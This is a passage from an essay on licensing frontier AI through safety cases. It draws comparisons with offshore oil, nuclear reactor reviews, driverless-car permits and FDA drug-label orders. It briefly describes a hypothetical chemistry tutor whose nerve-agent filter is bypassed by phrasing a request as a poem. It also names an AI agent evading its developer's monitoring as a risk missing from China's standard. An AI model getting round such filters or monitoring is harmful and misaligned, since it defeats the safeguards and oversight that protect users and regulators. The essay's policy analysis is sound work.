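Firms can game either approach, by finding gaps in rules or by getting a weak but persuasive safety case past a reviewer. China's standard leaves a fairly obvious gap because it suggests that developers use a bank of test questions to improve a model and then retest it. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but a firm that reuses the same questions in its official assessment will get an inflated score. Officials can guard against this by using questions the firm hasn't seen.

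Buhl and colleagues think regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, could happen under both approaches. Companies may find it easier to lobby over a general rule than over the review of one safety case, but a reviewer who relies on personal judgment has more room to do a company favors. A regulator that never has to write rules may also learn less about the technology and depend more on what companies tell it.

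The organizations that drafted China's standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state bodies. So companies with AI products helped decide how the government should test such products. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, because their engineers know which tests are practical, and a pass mark they helped choose could still be the right one. But a reader can't tell from the list of drafters who argued for 90%, or whether anybody wanted 99%. The standard does at least list its drafters. If a company persuaded a reviewer to accept a weak safety case, the public might see no record of it.

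Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, nobody understands it well enough to write good detailed rules for all of it, and developers have most of the expertise. They would still add specific rules for better-understood risks, and might make some safeguards compulsory.

They also suggest that rules could gradually replace safety cases. The first developer to build a model with a new and dangerous ability would have to argue from scratch that it was safe. After a few such reviews, the regulator might know which tests and safeguards worked, and could require them for later models of about the same ability. Its reviewers would then focus on whatever was new. Rules would also help with costs, because a year or two after an ability first appears, many smaller firms may be able to build models that have it, and they would struggle to write full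 safety cases.

The plan is sensible, but it assumes a model's ability is a good guide to its risk, even when its tools and uses change. The regulator would need to limit each rule to the uses its reviewers had examined, and go back to asking for a safety case for any other use.

### Filling in the template

Required content can also make a safety document worse. Once a regulator has published a list of headings, the firm's staff may fill in each one and stop. They have done what the regulator asked, and looking for other hazards takes time and might delay the license. Thompson and Taylor warned against a standard template for offshore safety cases for this reason.

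Marlow could make the same mistake. If the Agency had required the nerve agent test in five languages from the start, Marlow would have run it in all five, passed, and still not have thought of poetry. Its safety case would even have looked stronger, because it would have shown a good result for every requirement.

Lists also tend to reflect past accidents and worries. The offshore list includes a refuge partly because men died without one. The 31 risks in China's standard are mostly about what a chatbot might say, which was the obvious concern when the CAC began regulating chatbots. None mentions help with making biological weapons, or an AI agent that gets around its developer's monitoring. An official could perhaps fit the weapons under a catch-all item such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The agent is harder to fit anywhere because the problem is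 what it does rather than what it writes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) presents the country's pre-release checks as a foundation that could extend to more severe threats. To extend them that far, officials would have to add new kinds of tests as well as more questions.

The list in Schedule 6 of the offshore regulations couldn't be complete, so its last paragraph requires "Any other relevant details". An operator therefore can't claim that a hazard was irrelevant merely because the schedule didn't name it. But the paragraph gives no guidance on where to look for unlisted hazards, and an operator that hasn't looked for them won't know to include them.

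A better approach is to require the document to describe the search for hazards. The offshore rules do some of this by requiring an operator's management system to cover how it identifies and evaluates major hazards. An AI regulator could ask developers to record who looked for hazards beyond the list, how long they spent, what they tried and what they found. A firm could fake that record too, or assign the search to a junior employee for an afternoon. But a reviewer can ask to meet the people who did the search and can try a few ideas that aren't in the record, which for Marlow might have included typing in a poem.

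## Changes requested before the license is granted

A firm can't sell its AI until the regulator accepts the safety case, so even a polite request for changes is in effect a condition of the license. If one of the Agency's reviewers had thought to test Marlow's filter with a poem before Marlow got its license, she would only have needed to tell Marlow the result. Marlow would probably have fixed the filter and rewritten the chapter on safeguards, even if its engineers thought the complaint was unfair.

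Britain's offshore law makes this explicit. Under regulation 25(11) of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, when the regulator needs more information before it can accept a safety case, the operator must supply it on request and "make any necessary changes to the submitted safety case". The regulation doesn't say who decides which changes are necessary. That probably matters less than it seems to, because the regulator decides whether to accept the case, and an operator who wins an argument about the word "necessary" still can't start pumping oil. (The regulator can also order revisions to a case it has already accepted, but that is a separate power.)

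Regulation 25(5) lets the regulator demand documents even before there is a safety case to read. Once an operator has sent in a design notification for a planned production platform, the regulator can require a copy of any document it considers relevant to preparing the case. The operator gets a reasonable time to comply, which must be at least 14 days. Officials can therefore read the underlying documents before the operator has turned them into an argument, though they still have to know roughly what to ask for.

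### One reactor and 1,681 questions

Nuclear regulators have taken this kind of questioning further than almost anyone. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency examine a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or an operator, in a process called generic design assessment. In January 2017, the government asked them to begin assessing the UK HPR1000, a design that China General Nuclear Power Corporation and the French company EDF were proposing for Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex.

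The process is voluntary, and passing it doesn't give anyone permission to build. If a design passes, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation. Reactor designers want one because it settles many of the technical arguments before investors have committed money to a plant, and the government expects designers to go through the process. So ONR has a good deal of leverage even at this stage, without a legal ban.

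The assessment took five years, with a preparatory step followed by three increasingly detailed ones. According to ONR, the regulators publish technical reports at the end of each step. The applicants wrote the safety case, and ONR wrote its own evaluation of it. Because these are separate documents with different authors, readers can tell whose judgment they are reading, which readers of the German glyphosate assessment couldn't do.

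ONR's inspectors put their requests in writing. They use a "regulatory query" to request clarification or more information, and the more serious "regulatory observation" to identify a potential shortfall that the applicant must do new work to resolve. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) reports 1,681 queries and 56 observations, and the applicants responded to all of them. ONR and the applicants also held more than 900 technical meetings. Over 40 specialist inspectors worked on the final step alone, and ONR spent about £9.3 million over the whole assessment on outside contractors who helped it reach its judgments.

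Even with those resources, ONR's inspectors assessed only a sample of the more than 3,400 safety and security documents the applicants submitted during the final step.

Before the last step of the assessment, ONR's head of regulation for the project, Ana Gomez-Cobo, said her team had found no fundamental shortfall but that the applicants still had a lot of work to do. World Nuclear News' *UK HPR1000 moves to final design assessment stage* quotes her as saying that ONR had recorded the areas needing "further substantiation" as observations. The Environment Agency warned partway through that unresolved observations, including some about the long-term storage of spent fuel, could affect the final outcome.

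Some of the answers changed the reactor as well as the document, which makes the process hard to dismiss as "paper safety". According to ONR's report on mechanical engineering, the applicants improved the design of the crane over the spent fuel pool and of the equipment that handles fuel. They also looked harder at the risks of lifting the lid of the reactor vessel, and reduced them. In all, the applicants made 95 design modifications as a result of their work during the assessment. ONR's summary doesn't separate the modifications its inspectors prompted from those the engineers would have made anyway.

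ONR accepted the second version of the main safety report in early 2022, but left 243 findings for a future operator to resolve. It could postpone them because the operator would still need a site license, which ONR could withhold until it was satisfied. (Nobody has built the plant at Bradwell.) A regulator with only one approval to give has to be more careful about what it postpones. If an AI company needed permission only for public release, the regulator would have to enforce anything left for later through its powers over a product that people were already using.

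### American questions and a refusal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a similar exchange. Its staff send the applicant "requests for additional information", and the reply often includes marked-up pages for the next version of the applicant's safety report. NuScale, a company developing a small reactor, applied at the end of 2016 with about 12,000 pages, which it said had cost more than $500 million to prepare. When the NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, NuScale was on its fifth revision.

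The NRC certified the design in January 2023 and, like ONR, left some matters open. One was whether the steam generator tubes would stay intact if the water flow through them began to oscillate. Anyone who applies to build that version of the plant has to settle this question when they apply.

NRC rules allow the staff to deny an application if the applicant doesn't respond to a request within 30 days, or within another period the staff set. Oklo, a startup, applied in March 2020 to build a small reactor in Idaho. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because it still had significant gaps in its account of possible accidents and in how it classified safety equipment. Oklo was free to apply again. Denials like this are unusual, but applicants know about them, which gives them more reason to do what the NRC requests.

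### Permits for driverless cars

Regulators have gone further with driverless cars than with any other AI product in tying permission to a safety case. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed such a requirement in April 2025. It revised the text twice after public comments and finalized the rules on April 28, 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

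California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case much as AISI does. The manufacturer writes the case, which has to show that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV also lists 14 topics for the case to cover, from the expected size of the fleet to the delay between a car and the remote assistant helping it. A manufacturer that thinks a topic doesn't apply has to explain why.

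However, the manufacturer doesn't have to submit the whole safety case, only a "comprehensive description" of it and of the evidence behind it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous", and that the department made the change in response to comments. The change is understandable given the department's other duties, but a description is a summary by the party with the most interest in how it reads. The DMV may ask for any further information it needs to assess safety, but someone there has to suspect a problem first.

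No outside auditor has to examine the case either. The DMV reviews it and may consult experts. An application for a deployment permit costs $3,275, which suggests that California doesn't plan to ask as many as 1,681 questions. But a car is much simpler than a nuclear plant, and the DMV has other sources of money.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department first tells the manufacturer whether its application is complete. If the contents are deficient, the department issues a "notice of correction", and the manufacturer may resubmit with the required corrections. It must fix the deficiencies within one year of the original submission. The DMV can also refuse the permit outright if it decides that the cars would pose an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer can ask for a hearing. For testing permits, the DMV must deny an application that is still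 deficient after the manufacturer has had a reasonable chance to fix it. A robotaxi company must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, which has separate rules that the DMV's changes did not affect.

The international rules for automated driving that the United Nations adopted on June 24, 2026 also start from the manufacturer's own argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's delegate told a meeting in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. The management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, and the manufacturer must have it audited, according to UN News (2026).

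The UN rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. One, now UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an official body must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The approval authority there can withhold approval until the manufacturer improves its safety case, much as ONR withholds its confirmation. But countries that apply the regulation generally recognize each other's approvals, so the authority that reads the safety case may not be in the country where the cars are driven. During the drafting, Switzerland's delegate asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to the countries receiving the cars, and the British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer that found one country's questions too demanding might be tempted to apply in another.

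The other version sets a common technical standard that each country puts into effect through its own process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. This is the version that matters for the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval to sell them. If the federal government adopted the standard without changing that system, American manufacturers might have to write safety cases that no federal official would read before the cars went on sale. The requirement wouldn't give anyone the chance to delay the sale, but it could still do some good, since writing the case might reveal problems and investigators could use it after a crash.

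In Britain, the transport secretary can refuse a weak application to authorize a self-driving vehicle, but it isn't yet clear exactly what the company must write or who will audit it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorize these vehicles, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization later. A company must answer for how each authorized vehicle drives. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that this company submit a safety case with its application. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out draft safety principles for these decisions. The government aims to have the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027.

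### When silence means yes

When a review has no time limit, a company can't plan around the decision, which might take six months or four years. The regulator can also block a product by never deciding, without giving a reason that a court could examine. The obvious remedy is a deadline, but its effect depends largely on what happens if the regulator misses it.

In some systems, the applicant may go ahead unless the regulator objects by a deadline. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends its plans to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders it to hold off. Since 2006, EU law has applied a similar default to many permits for service businesses. This is reasonable when the regulator can stop the activity later, before much has gone wrong. Drug trials, for example, usually start with a few volunteers under medical supervision.

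American chemicals law used the same default on a larger scale from the late 1970s until Congress abandoned it in 2016. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and it could start production if the EPA took no action during the review period. This made requests for more data much weaker, because a company could wait out the review, although many agreed to extra time to avoid a formal order. Under the 2016 law, the EPA must decide on each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If the agency is late, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

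That refund is a good solution because it puts pressure on the regulator without rewarding the applicant for a weak submission. California's rule for driverless cars is tougher on the applicant. An application expires if the DMV has sent it back as incomplete or deficient and hasn't approved it within a year of the original submission. This gives a manufacturer a strong reason to reply quickly, but it could penalize one that replied promptly and waited months for the DMV to read its corrections. According to the Environment Agency, British regulators can extend a reactor assessment while the designer resolves outstanding issues.

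Deadlines can affect the quality of a review even when missing one doesn't lead to automatic approval. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied drugs that the FDA approved under review deadlines it had agreed to in return for industry fees. They found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data, and they published corrections but stood by their conclusion. The study can't show what any particular reviewer was thinking, but a tired official could plausibly decide not to ask another question if it meant missing the deadline.

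An AI regulator would face this pressure almost at once. A five-year assessment is possible for a reactor that will run for 60 years, but a frontier model may have a successor within months, so even a six-month review could end after the developer no longer wanted to sell the model. Some kind of deadline is probably unavoidable. Approving a model by default when the regulator misses the deadline would be a bad way to enforce it, particularly if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies.

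### Pressure to approve

A firm also has less reason to make the requested changes if it expects a politician to overrule the regulator. It can lobby instead and leave the safety case as it is.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set a limit of 18 months for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. The order enforces the limit by capping the fees that the NRC can charge for its reviewers' time. An application that takes too long isn't approved by default, but the agency has to find another way to pay for any further questions. The following month, Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. Presidents had long treated members of such commissions as removable only for cause, and the White House cited no specific failing.

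Supporters of the order have a case, because reviews were slow and expensive, applicants paid for them by the hour, and a coal plant may keep running if delays stop a new plant from being built. Some questions surely weren't worth asking. But a fixed time limit is a crude way to get rid of them, because it cuts off good questions too, and a reviewer who is running out of time may drop the ones that are hardest to answer.

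Britain has also been trying to speed up reviews. Under an arrangement it announced with the United States in 2025, ONR and the NRC are to accept parts of each other's assessments, aiming to cut reactor design reviews to about two years. That may save a lot of duplicated work, but if the NRC drops a question under its new deadline, ONR might not ask it either.

In August 2026, responsibility for ONR within the government moved from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which wants more nuclear plants. This is only a partial return to the arrangement Britain abandoned for offshore oil after Piper Alpha, because ONR is a separate public corporation with its own board and inspectors. But its chief executive now answers to the ministry that would lose the most if ONR refused a license.

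Firms can also apply pressure earlier, while a regulator is still deciding what it may ask for. Several of the DMV's changes between April 2025 and April 2026 followed industry comments, including the change that replaced full evidence with a description. Some of the objections were sensible, and the DMV published its reasons for each change, so outsiders can at least dispute those reasons.

### Judging its own advice

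A regulator can also get too involved. After 900 meetings, ONR's engineers will have influenced the design they are about to judge, which is partly the aim. The Environment Agency's *Statement of findings on initial assessment of General Nuclear System's UK HPR1000* describes the earliest stage as the one "when we can have most influence". Early changes are also cheaper, because moving a wall on a drawing costs far less than moving it once it is built in concrete.

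But suppose the Agency's reviewer reports the poem to Marlow and also tells its engineers to add a second filter that turns verse into prose and then checks it. They build it and resubmit. If the second filter turns out to be useless, she has to reject her own idea, and Marlow can fairly complain that it did what she asked. If she accepts the filter and a student gets hurt, Marlow will make the same complaint in court. One reason for having the firm write its own safety case was to make clear who is responsible for it, and detailed advice can undo that even if the Agency writes none of the document.

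ONR's procedure offers some protection against inspectors dictating the remedy. An observation identifies the potential shortfall, and the applicant then proposes a plan for resolving it and has to defend that choice. Inspectors can still end up more or less choosing the remedy if they reject several proposals in a row.

The argument over Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant EDF is building in Somerset, shows how hard it is to judge such changes afterward. EDF said in January 2024 that adapting the design to British rules had required 7,000 changes, which added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, reviewed some of the main modifications that resulted from its 2008 to 2012 assessment of the design. It concluded that they were, on balance, proportionate and that its approach was broadly consistent with that of regulators abroad.

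ONR may well be right. It knows the design better than almost anyone outside EDF, and it compared its decisions with those of other countries. But it was assessing its own earlier advice, and it would have been awkward to find that it had made a builder pour concrete for nothing, or that a change it had encouraged didn't make the plant safer. For Marlow's tutor, the Agency could reduce this problem fairly easily by giving the final version to a reviewer who hadn't attended any of the meetings.

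## Forcing a change after the license is granted

Once Marlow's chemistry tutor is on sale, the Agency can no longer get changes to the safety case just by waiting. Marlow earns money while the two sides argue, and students bear the risk of any delay. Without the power to order a revision, the Agency can only ask for one or withdraw the license, which would take the tutor away from every student who uses it for ordinary homework. Marlow can guess that the Agency won't do that over one chapter of the safety case.

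The FDA was in much the same position with prescription drugs until 2007. The safety document for a drug is its label, which includes prescribing information for doctors as well as the words on the package. A company can't start selling a drug until the FDA approves the label, which gives the agency leverage before approval. After approval, companies were "in a much stronger position", according to a Boston Globe story summarized in KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*.

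The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013), a guidance document for drug companies, lists three things the agency could do before 2007 if a company refused to change a label. It could start proceedings to withdraw its approval of the drug, warn the public itself, or take enforcement action on the ground that the missing warning made the drug "misbranded", the legal term for a product with a misleading label.

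None of these was a good way to get a paragraph of a drug's label changed. Gilhooley (2007) explains in *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* that a company could insist on a formal hearing before the FDA withdrew its drug. Partly because of such hearings, the agency took thirty years to remove a group of older drugs that didn't work. To go to court, the FDA had to persuade the Justice Department to take the case, and a company whose product the government tried to seize could demand a jury. A public warning was much quicker, but it didn't change the label.

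Withdrawing a drug could also hurt patients who were doing well on it despite its risks. In the hearing transcript *FDA's Drug Approval Process* (Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, 2005), Senator Richard Burr says that his 83-year-old father began to limp after he stopped taking Celebrex, an arthritis drug that had come under suspicion, and that he told his father to go back on it.

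### Twenty-two months, or fourteen

The senators held that hearing largely because of Vioxx, a similar drug made by Merck. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. Its main attraction was that it might cause fewer ulcers and less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or the older painkiller naproxen.

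Vioxx was easier on the stomach. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty testified at another hearing, the Senate Committee on Finance's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), that the rate of serious stomach and gut problems was 2.1 per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 4.5 on naproxen. But the rate of heart attacks was about five times as high on Vioxx, at 0.74 compared with 0.15. He estimated that if 1,000 patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, they would have 24 fewer stomach and gut problems and 6 more heart attacks.

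Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and that Vioxx hadn't harmed them. Psaty thought this highly unlikely, because other studies suggested that any protection from naproxen was far too small to explain the difference. According to Gilhooley, the FDA didn't accept Merck's theory either, but other studies that had found no effect of Vioxx on the heart influenced the agency.

Estimates of the delay in changing the label differ because they start from different dates. Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000. An FDA advisory committee discussed them in February 2001, and talks about the label began that month. The label changed on April 11, 2002. Senator Charles Grassley's figure of 22 months starts in June 2000, and Senator Edward Kennedy's "nearly 2 years" seems to cover the same period. The figure of 14 months in Gilhooley's article covers only the negotiations.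 David Graham, an FDA scientist who had studied the drug's risks, counted about 18 months from November 2000, when a medical journal published the trial.

The choice of starting point matters because a power to order new wording could have shortened only the last 14 months. During the first eight months, the FDA was still reviewing the results and preparing to take them to its committee, and a power to order changes does not help a regulator decide sooner whether they are needed.

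Merck kept promoting the drug during the talks. In September 2001, the FDA's marketing division told the company that some of its promotional material was "false, lacking in fair balance, or otherwise misleading". So the FDA could object to Merck's advertisements while still bargaining over the label.

At the 2005 hearing, Senator Patty Murray asked what had caused the delay. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, replied that the agency had no authority to tell a company "this is how your label has to look" and had to negotiate the wording and its placement. She said Merck had rejected many of the FDA's proposals, and the FDA had rejected most of Merck's. She thought more power to require changes would be "very helpful". She also said that label talks usually took only a few exchanges and weren't a problem, so Vioxx was an unusually bad case.

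The negotiated label was fairly mild. It described the trial and advised caution in patients with a history of heart disease, but said the significance of the heart findings was unknown. The new text appeared under "Precautions" rather than the more serious heading of "Warnings". The FDA also let Merck describe the benefit to the stomach and sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis.

Graham told the senators that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. If he was right, the same label a year earlier might not have prevented many heart attacks. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo also found more heart attacks and strokes. Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He extrapolated that range from the trials, and it covers all five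 years on the market, so it can't be used to work out how many people the 14 months of negotiation harmed.

The drug industry's trade association said the FDA already had enough power, and Steven Galson, a senior FDA official, said after the hearing that the agency hadn't asked for more. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA official who later ran the agency, said that the FDA's proposed wording often wasn't very good and that talks with the company improved it. That is a reasonable argument for having talks, but not for letting a company prolong them for 14 months.

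The FDA soon got a much stronger warning without any new power. In April 2005 it recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, for the family of painkillers that included Vioxx and Celebrex, and Pfizer added one to Celebrex. But Pfizer had just seen a competitor lose a drug with $2.5 billion in annual sales, so the FDA couldn't have expected the same cooperation in 2001.

### From letter to order

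In September 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order changes to drug labels, under section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Companies can also start changes to their own labels under separate rules. The FDA can order a change when it learns of "new safety information" about a serious risk. That information can come from a new study or a new analysis of existing data. In 2018, Congress clarified that the power covers drugs that turn out to be less effective than expected, and the FDA generally intends to use it in these cases when the reduced effectiveness creates a serious risk. The power doesn't apply to nonprescription drugs.

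The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft update of the 2013 guidance, describes the procedure. The agency sends the company a letter that describes the risk, gives the source of the information and proposes new text. The company then has 30 days to submit a revised label (in the FDA's words or its own) or a rebuttal explaining why the label doesn't need to change.

If the FDA agrees with the company's response, it aims to say so within 45 days. If it disagrees, the two sides have up to 30 days to discuss it, starting when the FDA receives the response. Within 15 days after that, the FDA either approves a text both sides have agreed on or can order the change. If the company ignores the first letter, the FDA can order the change without discussion.

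In the order, the FDA gives the exact wording and its place in the label, and explains why the company's proposal or rebuttal wasn't good enough. The company then has 5 days to appeal within the FDA, or 15 days to file the required label.

If both sides use all their time and the company doesn't appeal, the longest ordinary timetable looks like this:

| Day | Latest point for each step |
|---|---|
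| 0 | The FDA sends a letter with proposed text |
| 30 | The company submits a revised label or a rebuttal |
| 60 | Discussion ends |
| 75 | The FDA issues its order |
| 80 | The company's time to appeal runs out |
| 90 | The company files the ordered label |
| 105 | The FDA approves the filing, if it keeps to its usual 15 days |
| 115 | The company posts the new label on its website |

Day 90 is the most important of these, because the company can begin using the new label as soon as the FDA receives it. If the FDA had sent Merck such a letter on March 1, 2001, Merck would have had to file the ordered warning by May 30, more than ten months before the label actually changed.

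The FDA can extend the discussion if it thinks 30 days isn't enough, for example to consult an advisory committee, and the guidance sets no maximum for the extension. A company can also prolong the process by appealing to one level of management after another, because its 15 days to file start only when the FDA has reached a final decision. The company has to make each appeal within 5 days, but the guidance sets no deadline for the FDA to answer.

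A new label also has to reach the people who need it. Kweder told the senators that printing a label and getting it onto the shelves could take months even after an agreement. Posting the label online helps at least the doctors who check for it.

A company that neither files nor appeals in time breaks the law. The FDA can seek a fine of up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $1 million in a single proceeding. According to Gilhooley, the fine can double every thirty days if the violation continues, up to $10 million. These fines are small compared with the sales of a big drug. At its 2003 rate of sales, Vioxx earned Merck $250,000 in less than an hour.

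More seriously, a company in violation may not ship the drug across state lines, and the government can seize the product or ask a court for an injunction. Patients would then lose the drug, as under the old system, but the company can end the violation in an afternoon by filing text that the FDA has already written. The FDA's case is also simpler. Before 2007 it had to show that the drug was no longer safe with its existing label, or that the label was misleading. Now it can show that the company missed a deadline.

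The company can still demand a formal hearing before it pays a fine. When the law was new, Gilhooley wasn't sure whether the judge could reconsider whether the warning had been necessary. If so, a company might get a second chance to make the argument it had lost in the discussions, though it would risk a larger fine while it waited.

A risk that affects a whole class of drugs is harder to handle, because the FDA may have to agree on wording with many companies at once. *Safety Labeling Change Order Letters* (2011), from the trade publication Pink Sheet, lists class-wide changes among the agency's biggest problems with the new power. If each company bargained separately, doctors could read different warnings on drugs with the same risk. Under the 2025 draft, the FDA sends all the letters on the same day, generally sets one end date for the discussions, and tells every company if the proposed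 wording changes during them. It can then order any company that has not agreed to make the change, without delaying the others.

### Seventy orders

The FDA's online list of its orders, *Safety Labeling Change Orders*, had 70 entries by late May 2026, going back to July 2008. Only six date from 2018 or later. Five of those concern the brand-name drugs Plavix (a blood thinner), Prozac (an antidepressant), Clozaril (an antipsychotic), Addyi (for low sexual desire in women) and Tuxarin ER (a codeine cough medicine). The sixth is for a generic combination of a sedative and an antidepressant.

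There were even fewer than 70 separate disputes. Generic drugs account for 52 of the entries, and the FDA often sent several orders on the same day. On May 10, 2013, it sent ten, all for medicines containing codeine or a closely related drug. Some of these companies may never have objected to the new wording. A company that had stopped selling a drug but still held the approval might have ignored the letter, and the FDA can issue an order when a company doesn't respond.

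Companies object much more often than the FDA issues orders. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2015), an FDA notice about paperwork, estimated from the agency's experience that about 42 companies a year would send a rebuttal. The agency expected about 407 a year to post a new label after receiving a letter. The FDA has issued six orders since the start of 2018. If companies kept sending rebuttals at the estimated rate, they have sent more than 300 in that time.

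The gap could have several causes. Companies may give in during the discussions because they know an order is coming, in which case the power works well even though the FDA rarely uses it. The FDA may find some of the rebuttals convincing. Or it may weaken its wording to avoid a fight, which would be closer to what happened with Vioxx. The FDA expects orders to be rare and says its staff will talk to senior managers before issuing one. That is sensible for such a strong step, but it could also make staff a little too willing to settle.

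Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the FDA treats a letter about a single product as confidential and publishes only the resulting label. If it released the first letter once the talks were over, researchers could compare the wording it requested with the final label and see how long the change took.

### Before and after the law

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the 2007 law as a whole. The study followed all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2019 until the end of 2024. The FDA approved 164 of them before the law took effect in March 2008 and 396 afterward. It took some safety action on 130 of the drugs, or 23.2%, over a median follow-up of 12.1 years.

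To compare the two groups fairly, Doernberg and colleagues counted actions in the first five years after approval. The FDA acted on 34 of the earlier drugs (20.7%) and 57 of the later ones (14.4%). The later rate was 0.69 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.02, which narrowly includes no change. Even a real drop could mean that the FDA was catching more problems before approval or that it was missing more afterward.

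They also compared how long the FDA took to act, adjusting for differences between the drugs. The time to the first action was 0.40 times as long after the law, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 1.07, so this wasn't statistically significant either. The difference was clearest among drugs on which the FDA acted within five years, for which the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That is encouraging, but it leaves out every drug on which the FDA acted later or not at all.

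None of these figures measures the labeling power directly. Doernberg and colleagues counted withdrawals for safety reasons, added boxed warnings and public safety communications. The FDA could already issue public warnings before 2007, and it doesn't need section 505(o)(4) for a withdrawal. Many label changes don't involve a boxed warning. The 2002 change to the Vioxx label didn't, so a similar change today would count only if the FDA also issued a safety communication.

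The study also measures time from approval, and the FDA may not learn of a risk until years later. A drug whose problem took four years to discover and three months to add to the label would look much the same in the data as one whose problem took three years to discover and fifteen months to add, even though only the second company would have delayed the change. The 2007 law also strengthened the monitoring of drugs on the market and let the FDA require new studies, and either could have led to earlier action. To test the effect of the labeling power itself, researchers would need the dates of the confidential letters.

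### Stopping the platform

British offshore law instead lets the regulator direct the operator of an oil or gas installation to revise a safety case that is already in force (regulation 25 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*). The regulator chooses the subjects to be revised and must explain why it believes each revision is necessary, but the operator drafts the new text.

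The operator must send back the full safety case with the revisions clearly marked, and gets at least 28 days to do so. The revisions take effect only if the regulator accepts them. If the regulator doesn't accept a revision, it can suspend the whole safety case, again with reasons, and the operator must then stop running the installation. The regulator can lift the suspension once it is satisfied that doing so won't put anyone's health and safety at risk.

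The British 28 days are a minimum, unlike the FDA's 30 days, which are a maximum that keeps a company from stalling while patients take the drug. The minimum protects the operator from having to produce a new analysis of the fire pumps, for example, within a few days. Regulation 25 doesn't limit how much longer the regulator can allow, or how long it can take to read the result. A patient regulator and a slow operator could exchange drafts for a long time while the platform runs on the old safety case.

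A suspension is a much bigger threat than the FDA's fines. It cuts off the operator's income from the platform, so the cost grows with the size of the business and with each day of delay. It also reduces the danger, because less can go wrong on a platform that has stopped production.

Suspension is also easier to use than withdrawal, because the regulator only has to decide that a platform shouldn't operate until someone fixes the safety case, not that it should never operate again. If the regulator is wrong, the operator loses some weeks of production and can then resume work. But Regulation 25 doesn't provide a smaller penalty for a smaller fault, and operators know that a regulator probably won't shut down a large platform over one unclear paragraph.

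The regulator may also suspend a safety case when it doesn't accept a revision that the operator has submitted, but the wording is less clear about an operator that submits nothing. The regulator has other powers under general health and safety law, including prosecution and orders to stop dangerous work, so an operator probably wouldn't benefit from staying silent. A new law could avoid the question by treating a missed deadline as a rejected revision, much as the FDA can go straight to an order when a company doesn't reply.

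Whether a regulator can threaten to stop a product also depends on who needs it. If an oil platform closes for a month, the operator loses money, but other producers can probably make up most of the oil. If a pharmacy runs out of a heart drug, some patients may not have a good substitute. That helps explain why American law concentrates on getting a drug's label changed quickly while the drug stays on sale. The threat also depends on whether the company can stop the product. A developer can switch off a frontier model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

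### Exact words or a new draft

The regulator also has to write more under the FDA's system than under the British one. An FDA order contains the finished text, so the company has nothing left to draft and little room for delay. In a British direction, the regulator identifies a problem and leaves the solution to the operator. The regulator then has to judge whether the solution is good enough, and the argument starts again if it isn't.

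Specifying the exact words works well for a drug label because the new passage may be only a few sentences long. The FDA has often seen the trial results and the reports of side effects, so it can write the passage without much help. Also, if the evidence supports a warning that a drug may cause heart attacks, that warning is accurate without any change to the drug.

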